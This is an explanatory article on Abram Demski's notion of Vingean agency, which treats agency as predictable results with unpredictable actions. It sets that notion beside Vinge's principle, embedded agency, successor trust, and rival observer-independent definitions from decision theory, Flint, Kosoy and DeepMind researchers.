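# Vingean agency: defining an agent by predictable results and unpredictable actions

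## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Abram Demski, a researcher in AI theory, proposed Vingean agency in August 2022 as one answer to what makes something an agent. On this view, an observer sees agency in a thing when the observer can predict its results from its goals but cannot predict its actions. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, an American science fiction writer and mathematician, who ran into the difficulty behind the idea as a young author. Most later thinking about that difficulty took place on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California.

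### A character smarter than the author

In 1962, during his last year of high school, Vinge planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. The plot included experiments on a chimpanzee, and Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that his younger sister said the rest sounded dull. He wrote the chimpanzee's story as "Bookworm, Run!", sold it to the magazine editor John W. Campbell, and put off the "important" story about the human hero, which never appeared. Vinge did once try to write something similar, and Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces his recollection of how Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

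A human author can work out what a clever chimpanzee would do, but to show a superhumanly clever person making an equally clever plan, the author has to come up with the plan.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia with much of its material on AI safety.) The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. You do not play that well, so you cannot predict its moves. Its programmers gave up the ability to predict them when they built a machine that played better than they did.

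The rule does not hold in a game as small as noughts and crosses, where everybody can learn the best play and no amount of intelligence will produce a surprising move. It also assumes that the predictor has no mechanical help. A commenter on Arbital's article objected that anyone could work out every move Deep Blue makes by following its program with pencil and paper. This is true, but it would take hopelessly long. Vinge's Principle is about what a reasoner can work out in the time available. Authors have always relied on having more time than their characters, spending a month on a plan that the character forms in a second.

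Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would steer the game toward a win, and they expected it to succeed. As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more sure of the final result, a combination Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the modern chess engine Stockfish in the same terms, with Stockfish checkmating its human opponent whatever the human tries.

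### The drive to the airport

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already described this state of mind with a more everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, the visitor cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on. Yet before getting in, the visitor can predict that the car will end up at the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.

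Predicting a result usually means working through the steps that lead to it. To find out where the planets will be next year, an astronomer starts from where they are now and computes forward. Some problems allow a shortcut. For example, a coin that starts on heads and is turned over once a minute will show heads again after a hundred minutes, because a hundred is even. But the same shortcut also gives the face at any minute in between, such as minute 37. The visitor can predict the end of the journey without predicting any of the steps or knowing the starting point. This prediction relies on knowing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the roads.

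Yudkowsky, a weak chess player, can only guess Kasparov's next move by looking for the best move he can see. He would do the same for "Mr. G", a grandmaster well short of the world title, so his guesses for the two men agree in every position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a belief about the final position of a game between them. He puts more probability on positions in which Kasparov has won than on draws and wins for Mr. G, and the amount he puts there expresses how much better he thinks Kasparov is. The class of winning positions is vast and vague, but it excludes losses and draws, so the belief can be tested.

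Readers objected that knowing the outcome but not the actions is unremarkable, because every control system produces that situation. One commenter pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everybody knows the ball will drop into the hole. Another said that with a thermostat set to 20°C, one can forecast the room's temperature indefinitely without being able to forecast when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

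The thermostat is the harder of the two cases because it does reach its result by varying what it does. The objection seems right about the airport drive but fits Deep Blue less well. The heating is unpredictable because the weather is, and an observer with a good weather forecast and a guest list could predict the heating, whereas Deep Blue's moves remain unpredictable to an opponent who can see the whole board. A third commenter replied to the pinball example that you can derive from the odds of each bounce that the ball will reach the bottom, but you can't derive Kasparov's win from a weak player's odds for each of his moves.

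### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital makes that last thought precise by having you write down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's moves. Your forecasts can be well calibrated even if you know very little chess. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each of them 5 percent, the things you call 5 percent likely will happen one time in twenty. If you know something about the game, you can do better by giving lower probabilities to moves that lose a piece for nothing.

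A second opponent, RandomBlue, has no chess knowledge of its own. In each position, it draws a move at random, using the same probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's possible moves.

In every position, you make the same prediction about the next move whether your opponent is Deep Blue or RandomBlue, because RandomBlue is constructed to guarantee this. But you can predict that Deep Blue will beat you and that you will beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue is weaker than you because you always play the best move you can see, while RandomBlue plays that move only when its random draw selects it, and sooner or later the draw selects a blunder.

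Suppose the game comes down to ten turns. At each turn your opponent has two moves, one that keeps a won position and one that loses. You cannot tell which is which, so you give each move a probability of 1/2, whether your opponent is Deep Blue or RandomBlue. You still expect Deep Blue to find the right move all ten times, while RandomBlue will do so with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

By the ordinary rules of probability this ought to be impossible. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each taken given the moves before it:

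P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

If every factor is the same for the two opponents, the product is the same for every possible game. The rules of chess determine which games are wins, so anyone who did all the multiplication would have to give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same chance of winning. You can hold both beliefs only because you haven't done the multiplication, and there are too many possible chess games for you ever to do it.

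In technical terms, you lack logical omniscience, the ability to know every consequence of what you believe. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience. *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates what the theory leaves out by asking whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. The sensible probability is 50 percent, even though the digit is mathematically determined. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, by Soares and Fallenstein, uses the example of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly elaborate contraption that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Standard probability theory can represent a reasoner who does not know which machine is in the box, but not one who knows exactly which machine it is and still cannot tell where the ball will come out because the machine is too complicated to trace.

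The puzzle disappears if the observer is logically omniscient. In the toy game, such an observer would see the winning move at each of the ten turns and assign probability 1 to Deep Blue playing it. RandomBlue, which draws its moves from those forecasts, would then play as well as Deep Blue.

The airport drive differs from chess because the visitor is missing facts. Even a perfect reasoner without a map could be unsure of every turn and still sure of the arrival, because it would not know which turns lead to the airport. The weaker chess player knows the rules and can see the whole board, and lacks only computation.

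You also learn different things from a surprising move by each opponent. Suppose you thought Deep Blue would probably play move *x* and gave another move, *z*, a 1 percent chance, but Deep Blue plays *z*. You know that Deep Blue, roughly speaking, estimates its prospects after each available move and plays the one with the highest estimate. So you learn that *z* scored higher than every other move, including *x*. If *x* were merely worse than you thought, that would explain why *z* beat *x* but not why it beat all the rest. It is more likely that *z* is much stronger than you realized, so you should lower your expectations for the game.

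If RandomBlue plays *z*, you learn that it randomly drew a move with a 1 percent chance. You still think *z* is a poor move, so you can expect to win sooner.

### When to treat a thing as having goals

Predicting what Deep Blue will do by asking what would help it win is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which we predict a thing by treating it as having beliefs and goals. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains that Dennett compares this with the physical stance, which uses a system's physical makeup and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which uses how its makers meant it to work. Someone who knew a chess program line by line could in principle predict its every move from the design stance. An opponent doesn't have time to do that during a game, so they ask what a good player would do.

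Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) briefly discusses when this stance is worth taking. The post is mainly about optimization power, a measure in bits of how unlikely a result at least as good would be without the optimizer, but it also sets two conditions for attributing goals to a mind. The first is that stating what the mind wants and how capable it is must save more words in describing what happens than the statement itself takes. The observer need not know the goals beforehand and can use some of the evidence to infer them, as long as the resulting predictions still give a net saving.

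The second condition is that no better description leaves out goals. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is a simpler description than "it wants to land heads" and predicts the same result. Yudkowsky calls this condition "epistemic" rather than physical, and adds that a powerful enough mind might not need the intentional stance even for a human being, because it could model the regularities of a human brain as people model the moving parts of a machine.

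Dennett had met much the same thought as an objection. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, it grew out of his answer to an earlier objection. We can predict a lectern from the intentional stance by saying that it wants to stay where it is, so why doesn't it have beliefs? Dennett answered that a true believer is a system we need the intentional stance to predict reliably and in quantity, whereas physics works just as well for the lectern. The new objection imagines Martian scientists so advanced that physics works just as well for human beings, which would seem to make people no more than lecterns to them. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett grants that the Martians could predict the whole human future from physics, but holds that they would still miss something "perfectly objective", patterns in human behavior that only the intentional stance brings out.

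So Dennett and Yudkowsky both accept that a mind could predict people without ascribing goals to them. Dennett thinks such a mind would miss something real. Yudkowsky's two-sentence remark does not address whether it would.

### Agents smaller than their world

Real observers, unlike the Martians, are embedded agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the term by contrasting two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He acts on the game only through the controller and sees it only through the screen, and he can hold in his head the entire game and every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, the embedded agent, is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made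 of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

Alexei's exact mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so it is always more powerful than the environments it reasons about. For years, the claim that AIXI fails as a model of embedded agents was more often asserted than proved. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state the failures precisely and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of what it has to predict.

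Emmy has no such theory. Because she is smaller than her world, she may know its laws and still be able to work out only a few of their consequences. This puts her in the weak chess player's position toward almost everything, including herself. If she learns, rewrites her own code, or builds a machine to help her, her world will contain an agent smarter than she is now, and she must decide beforehand whether to trust it.

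MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, uses the term Vingean reflection for an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. Demski and Garrabrant describe the aim as trusting that one's future self will apply its intelligence to one's goals, without being able to predict precisely what it will do. People do this all the time. For example, someone about to drive in a new city plans the route but not each step, trusting their later self to handle the details.

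The textbook theory of rational choice does not easily justify this trust. One of its methods is backward induction, in which the agent checks what its successor would do in each situation and reasons back from there. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a parent agent able to do this would already know all of its successor's actions, so the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Logical omniscience is again a problem. If an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, the theory cannot distinguish "my future actions will be rational" from "I will follow this particular best policy, which I can write out now".

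Researchers at MIRI therefore turned to agents that use formal proofs. Such an agent proves that its successor will act only after showing that the action serves the goal, but never proves which action the successor will take. This respects Vinge's Principle, but Demski and Garrabrant describe two problems that are hard to avoid together. Agents that trust their successors because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, by a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If agents instead trust their successors for no reason, they can put off a task forever, always confident that they will do it later.

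Work on the problem has since moved toward agents that weigh probabilities, for which Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch the first results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. In their simplest theorem, an agent chooses its entire policy, one action for every possible observation, in a single step. If rewards depend only on outward behavior, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find the theorem unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one step has no later decisions to trust. In a second theorem, the agent makes each choice separately, unsure of the others, which is closer to what Vinge's Principle requires. The proof assumes that the separate choices will not work against one another, and Demski and colleagues concede that this is close to assuming that the agent believes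 its own decisions are good.

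## Demski's view: agency depends on what the observer knows

On 24 August 2022, Demski published a short post on LessWrong proposing a notion of agency based on Vingean uncertainty. MIRI had earlier studied how an agent can trust a successor it cannot predict. Demski asked whether being unpredictable in this way to some observer is part of what makes something an agent.

### Alice and Bob

In the post, Alice is the agent and Bob is the observer. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as well as she would by following the best plan he could think of for her.

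Like Deep Blue's opponent, Bob can't predict what Alice will do next. To narrow down the possibilities, he has to ask what would help or hurt her goals. Demski thinks this is in some sense the best case for treating something as an agent, because Bob understands Alice purely as a goal-seeking force.

Bob might learn facts about the world, or he might get better at working out the consequences of what he already believes. Demski holds that once Bob is smarter than Alice in either respect, she no longer has Vingean agency. A street map and the traffic reports would give the visitor on the way to the airport the first kind of advantage, and vastly more computing power would give Deep Blue's opponent the second. In both cases the agency disappears because the observer has changed, even though the agent is the same as before.

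Demski describes a spectrum from an Alice who knows everything Bob knows and more to an Alice whose behavior is so simple that Bob can predict all of it. In between, each knows some things the other doesn't, as is the case with most people. Demski suggests that Yudkowsky's optimization power is arguably a formal version of Vingean agency, while a definition of optimization by the researcher Alex Flint belongs at the predictable end. The representation theorems of decision theory also assume an observer who can predict every choice, and Demski worries that theorists who always take this observer's perspective will overlook part of what agency is.

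Bob can know more than Alice, though, and still be unable to predict her. A grandmaster watching a beginner knows far more chess but can't predict which blunder the beginner will make. The grandmaster also lacks confidence that the beginner's moves will turn out well, which is the other half of the Vingean combination. To reach the predictable end of the spectrum, Bob has to know how Alice in particular makes her choices, and Demski's description of Bob becoming "smarter" leaves this out.

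### One notion of agency, or the only one

Demski first presents Vingean agency as one notion of agency, not necessarily "The" notion. This leaves room for other kinds of agency that would remain however much the observer knew. In a footnote, Demski suggests that Vingean agency might be extended into "the" definition if being an agent just means having Vingean agency from some perspective.

Demski uses ants as an example. From Demski's perspective they have minimal Vingean agency, because Demski understands how they find the food in the house. (Roughly, an ant that finds crumbs lays a scent trail on the way home, and other ants follow it.) But Demski can easily adopt the perspective of somebody who doesn't know this, for whom ants "simply find the food", and usually does, because it takes less computation. Someone deciding where to keep the sugar, for example, only needs to know that the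 ants will get to it.

Bob can't predict Alice, whereas Demski knows how the ants do it and chooses to ignore the details. So the footnote covers knowledge that an observer sets aside as well as knowledge that an observer lacks. This is a reasonable extension for reasoners with limited computing power, but it makes the wider definition very easy to satisfy. A pinball could count as an agent for an observer who ignores gravity and sees only that the ball ends up in the hole. Demski would need to limit which perspectives count to exclude the pinball, but the footnote sets no such limit.

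### Goals without beliefs

Modeling something as an agent usually means attributing beliefs and goals to it, which decision theory represents as probabilities and utilities. Demski points out that Bob has little use for Alice's probabilities. He doesn't think she is mistaken about anything, so his own beliefs are his best guide to hers.

Suppose Bob knows that Alice wants cheese. When she sets off in some direction, he can usefully conclude that she thinks there is cheese that way. But he can also skip this step and conclude that there probably is cheese that way. Demski's reason is that Bob's estimate of Alice's beliefs always matches his own beliefs "in expectation", meaning on average over everything he thinks she might believe. For any statement X:

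E_Bob[P_Alice(X)] = P_Bob(X)

This follows from ordinary probability theory if Bob assumes that Alice believes what he would believe if he had her extra evidence. He doesn't know what that evidence is. But if he averages over what it might be, weighting each possibility by how likely he thinks it is, he gets back the probability he started with. If he expected her evidence to raise his probability on average, he should have raised it already. (Demski's later formal work gives the name endorsement to this readiness to adopt another's conclusion on learning it.)

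Put numbers on the cheese. It lies either to the left or to the right of a junction, and Bob thinks the two are equally likely. Alice has sniffed the air. Bob knows that the smell points the right way nine times in ten, but not which way it pointed this time. So he thinks it equally likely that she is 90 percent sure of the left and that she gives it only 10 percent. His expectation of her probability for the left is

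½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

which is the same as his own.

Then Alice turns left, and Bob infers that the smell pointed left. By Bayes' rule, his probability that the cheese is on the left becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

which is now Alice's probability too. He could have reached the same figure by treating her as a cheese detector that is right nine times in ten, without a thought about what she believes.

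The match holds only on average. Suppose Bob also thinks there is an even chance that Alice has seen the cheese. After she turns left, her probability is either 1 or 0.9, and his is 0.95. Hers differs from his either way, but his expectation of hers is still 0.95.

### The physicist and the mechanic

A commenter objected that this works for isolated beliefs but not for whole worldviews. Bob may know many of Alice's particular beliefs without being able to fit them together. The commenter thought Bob should keep a separate list of these beliefs to predict Alice on closely related matters. Demski replied that this sounded like the middle of the spectrum. If Alice knows strictly more than Bob, Bob already accepts everything he knows she believes, so a separate list adds nothing.

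The commenter had meant the end of the spectrum, however, and gave an example. Bob is a mediocre physicist and Alice has just invented general relativity. Bob knows she believes that "time and space are relative", but he doesn't know what this means, so he can't use it to predict anything. He should keep using Newton's physics to predict physical events, even when this requires assumptions that contradict Alice's belief.

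Demski answered that Bob can believe the sentence too, without understanding it, and that Bob's own beliefs are still his best guide to what Alice will do. Similarly, you expect a car mechanic to open the hood, get under the car and pick up a wrench, but you don't know which of these a particular fault calls for. If you listed things that mechanics believe, such as "wrenches are often needed", you would find that you also believe wrenches are sometimes useful, but your belief is too vague to let you do the repair.

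Another commenter thought Bob could keep using Newton's physics without contradicting Alice. After reading in her notebook that time and space are relative, he could conclude that Newton's physics is an approximation and try to work out how far off it might be.

Demski's answer allows Bob to have beliefs that don't fit together, and Demski says that a reasoner with limited computing power doesn't need one big coherent model. But the equality between Bob's probability and his expectation of Alice's comes from the rules of probability, which Bob may break if his beliefs don't fit together. The equality is then a standard for him to aim at, and it will sometimes fail.

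Demski then found a harder case. Whenever Alice says that something is relative, she starts writing unfamiliar mathematics on the whiteboard. Bob can't read any of it as statements, or even tell where one equation ends and the next begins, so he has nothing to agree with. He may notice that the letter beta comes up a lot. To predict what she will do at the whiteboard, he has to track her habits, which he can't infer from his own view of the best thing to do. Demski ended the comment unsure what to make of this.

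The whiteboard example casts some doubt on the view of Alice as purely a force that seeks a goal. Bob can be much less capable than she is and still know things about her behavior that he didn't work out from her goals. Chess players, for example, often know that a stronger opponent likes a certain opening. The whiteboard doesn't show that Bob must track Alice's beliefs, because he has no idea what beliefs the symbols express.

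### Evidence that the agent lacks

Another reply approached the spectrum using a mathematical definition of agency by Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher working toward a general theory of intelligent agents. The definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Kosoy has also proposed a scheme for building AI that helps its user. *PreDCA*, an overview of that scheme, describes a first step of characterizing what makes something an agent and what its utility function is. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it.

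The difficulty, as Kosoy explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), is that any behavior at all maximizes some utility function, namely one that rewards behaving in exactly that way. Kosoy's remedy is to charge for complexity. Take a goal and a set of starting beliefs by which the behavior does well, and find the least complex program that would do at least as well. The agency score g is roughly what is left after paying for the goal and the beliefs:

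g = C(program) − C(goal) − C(starting beliefs)

C stands for complexity in bits, and the score uses whichever goal and beliefs make g largest. Suppose the program has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the goal 50 and the beliefs 150. Then g is 800. The contrived goal of doing exactly what this program does would have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so g would be no more than about zero.

An earlier version, which the reply seems to have in mind, also counts computing time and memory, with adjustable weights. It uses the logarithm of the running time, so at a weight of one, doubling the time adds one bit. In chess, a very short program can play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. If computing has zero weight, this program takes few bits beyond those needed for the rules and the goal of winning, so even a perfect player scores close to zero. Strong play can earn a high score if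 the weight is large, because the search then adds many bits.

So the same system can look like an agent where computing is scarce but not where it is plentiful. The commenter matched scarcity with Demski's Vingean end and plenty with the predictable end. The two ideas are similar, but g doesn't measure Bob's ignorance. Calculating g requires the agent's complete behavior, which Bob doesn't have, and two observers who agree on the prices should get the same score whatever else either of them knows.

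Kosoy's definition also attributes beliefs to the agent at every point on the spectrum, and the commenter thought this was right. Another agent's beliefs can differ from yours in predictable ways because you have seen evidence that it hasn't. A very intelligent agent might have inferred the missing fact from some pattern you don't know about, but you can't assume it has. Even an AI of unlimited intelligence would have trouble working out certain facts without any information from outside.

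Demski assumes that Alice knows everything Bob knows. That assumption is false if Bob moved the cheese from left to right while Alice was away. He should then be sure that the cheese is on the right but expect her to look on the left, so the equality fails and he has to keep track of two sets of beliefs. By Demski's own description, Bob and Alice are somewhere in the middle of the spectrum.

Still, the reply shows how strong the assumption is. If you play poker against a champion, you can't predict the champion's bets, but you can predict that the champion will have your money by the end of the evening, so you see Vingean agency in the champion. Yet the champion can't see your cards, so when you are dealt four aces, you know that the champion underestimates your hand. An observer can therefore see Vingean agency in an opponent and still have good reason to track its beliefs. Demski's argument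 for ignoring them covers only the extreme case, in which the opponent knows everything the observer knows.

### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), like Demski, make agency relative to something outside the agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they approach the question through reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by pursuing rewards.

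They start from a standard definition, under which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. A frame is a set of four commitments, one for deciding whether each of these conditions holds.

The boundary between an agent and the world can shift. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. In the comments on Demski's post, one commenter, who also made agency relative to an observer, wanted the agent to store and update its model of the world inside its own boundary. Demski objected that whatever keeps a belief accurate usually extends well beyond that boundary. A student's knowledge, for instance, depends on notebooks and teachers as well as on the student.

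According to Abel and colleagues, whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables one includes in a causal model of it. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the change must be in its rule, which is fixed.

Goals are the most important case, and their example is a thermostat. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be described as having the goal of doing so. By the same reasoning, a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Calling some of these goals meaningful and others empty requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of whether it is useful to describe the thing as having goals.

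They call these choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that judging agency requires standards, and some standards may be better than others. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof of the main claim to future work.

Agency in the sense of Abel and colleagues depends on a frame that the observer chooses, whereas Vingean agency depends on what an observer like Bob doesn't know. Two people might agree on where the thermostat ends, what its goal is and what counts as adapting, and so agree that it is an agent under Abel and colleagues' definition. If only one of them has the weather forecast and the guest list, only that person can predict when the heating will come on, and the thermostat will have more Vingean agency for the other. Even an observer who could predict the thermostat perfectly could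 keep the same frame and still call it an agent in Abel and colleagues' sense.

The two views are most similar on Dennett's test. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames. How much an observer gains by predicting a thing from its goals depends on how well that observer could predict it otherwise. Under that principle, Bob's knowledge would therefore help determine which frame he should use.

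## The opposing view: agency belongs to the system itself

Many researchers want agency to be a fact about the agent that doesn't depend on the observer. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that the frames of Abel and colleagues make agency "a property of perspective" rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection applies even more strongly to Vingean agency. Two people can at least agree on a frame, but a system can stop being a Vingean agent for one of them when that person gets a map that makes its actions predictable.

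Other definitions of agency don't refer to anyone's ignorance. Decision theorists define an agent by the pattern of its choices, Alex Flint by the states that a physical system settles into, and a group mostly at DeepMind by what a system would do if its actions had different effects.

### Choices that fit a pattern

A representation theorem proves that choices obeying certain rules can be described as maximizing expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in 1944. It deals with lotteries, which give stated probabilities of various outcomes, and it has four axioms:

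- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery that gives either A or C.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it likes a chance *p* of B, and otherwise C, at least as much as the same chance of A, and otherwise C.

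An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(lottery) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome O₁, and so on. The choices fix u except for its zero point and unit. Demski sums up the result in a short reference entry by saying that rational decisions are the ones that are best in the average case.

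The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to find the utility function u of a traveler who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An observer sets u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then offers the traveler lotteries between those two cities, raising the chance of Cardiff until the traveler is indifferent between the lottery and a trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, u(Bangkok) = 3/4. Any two observers with a full record of the traveler's choices would reach the same figure, whatever else they knew.

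Real choices seldom come with stated probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, assigns a miserable walk to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. If preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a utility function and a unique probability function, which decision theorists usually interpret as the agent's beliefs. On this view, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely.

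To get this result, Savage needs preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. With two kinds of weather and three kinds of walk, there are 3² = 9 acts. One of them gives a miserable wet walk even if it stays dry, which nobody could choose to do. Savage also requires events of arbitrarily small probability, so the number of acts is infinite. Richard Jeffrey's later theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the theorem, removes the nonsensical acts. But Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, including ones it cannot affect, such as those about next weekend's weather, and its preferences may not determine a unique set of beliefs.

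So to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices in this way, an observer must first know all of its choices, including those it will never face. Demski objects to this because an observer who already knows every choice has no uncertainty left, which rules out Vingean agency from the start.

The complaint applies more to the method than to the theorem, which holds even for preferences that nobody has recorded. An observer can also predict new choices from a few known ones. For example, an observer who knows that Bangkok is worth 3/4 to the traveler, and assumes the axioms hold, can predict that the traveler will prefer an 80 percent chance of Cardiff to a trip to Bangkok. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory omits what is puzzling about Deep Blue. Their agent picks directly among lotteries over results, so an observer who knows what the agent wants never has to work out which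 move will bring it about.

The theorems also make a poor definition of agency because many people violate the axioms. Maurice Allais found a famous example in the 1950s. In one version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. If they maximize expected utility, then

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0)

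But many of the same people prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400, which requires the opposite inequality. No utility function fits both choices. Decision theorists mostly treat the axioms as standards of rationality, so they can call these people irrational or revise the axioms without denying that these people are agents.

Even when the axioms hold, the result is a description that fits the choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports the objection that Savage's probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. This is a serious gap for someone who wants agency to belong to the system itself.

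### Systems that return to their course

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system in physical terms. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

One example is a computer finding the square root of two. The program starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.41421…, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. (Flint allows any number as the new guess, but a negative one would send the program to minus the square root of two. The basin is smaller than Flint suggests.)

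A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom wherever you put it. So is a tree, because it will grow a new trunk if you cut it down. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. Neither is a satellite, which follows a new orbit if you push it out of its old one. A capped bottle of water isn't one either, because the cap keeps the water in but a water molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back.

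Flint doesn't ask which part of the system does the optimizing. A robot moving a vase is easy to distinguish from the vase, but a tree has no separate part that optimizes the rest. Flint also treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley will stop behind a barrier, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The system with the robot can recover from more kinds of disturbance, so it optimizes more strongly.

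Demski puts this definition at the opposite end of the spectrum from Vingean agency because it is written from the viewpoint of someone who knows the whole system and can predict its path through time. Such a person can still identify the basin and the target. But recognizing an optimizing system doesn't require that much knowledge. Flint points out that a sleeping dog, moved a few inches, still finds its water bowl when it wakes up. The owner can be sure of this without being able to predict the dog's steps. So Flint's definition also covers many cases where an observer would see Vingean agency.

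Flint's definition of an optimizing system covers more than agents. Flint says a tree, for example, is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. *Defining optimization*, a statement of one research group's aims, also counts simple systems with attractors as optimizers, and treats agents as a more interesting class of optimizer. A reviewer of Flint's essay thought the definition was missing learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that requirement, the reviewer argued, runaway global warming would count as optimizing for higher temperatures.

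### If actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) similarly propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, however well it stops the water, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

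Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the cheese is then moved so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will start choosing left. It will also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four. If both things change at once, right is again the better choice, with a chance of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.7.

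An experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by changing the setup so that its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that identifies the decisions and goals in a system. They prove that it gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

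None of this depends on being unable to predict the mouse. An observer who could predict every step would get the same experimental results as one who couldn't. The definition also avoids a problem with describing agents as systems whose behavior can be compressed by stating a goal, an idea close to Yudkowsky's test of whether talk of goals saves words. Kenton and colleagues point out that a single choice between left and right is already too short to compress, and that the rock in the pipe could pass as an agent. (Yudkowsky's second condition, that no better description leaves out goals, would exclude the rock.)

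The observer still has to decide which variables to include. If the model leaves out the cheese but includes the mouse's position, the algorithm will label the position as the goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and Abel and colleagues use it as evidence that agency depends on a frame. This dependence is weaker than Demski's, because observers who use the same variables should agree even if some know more than others.

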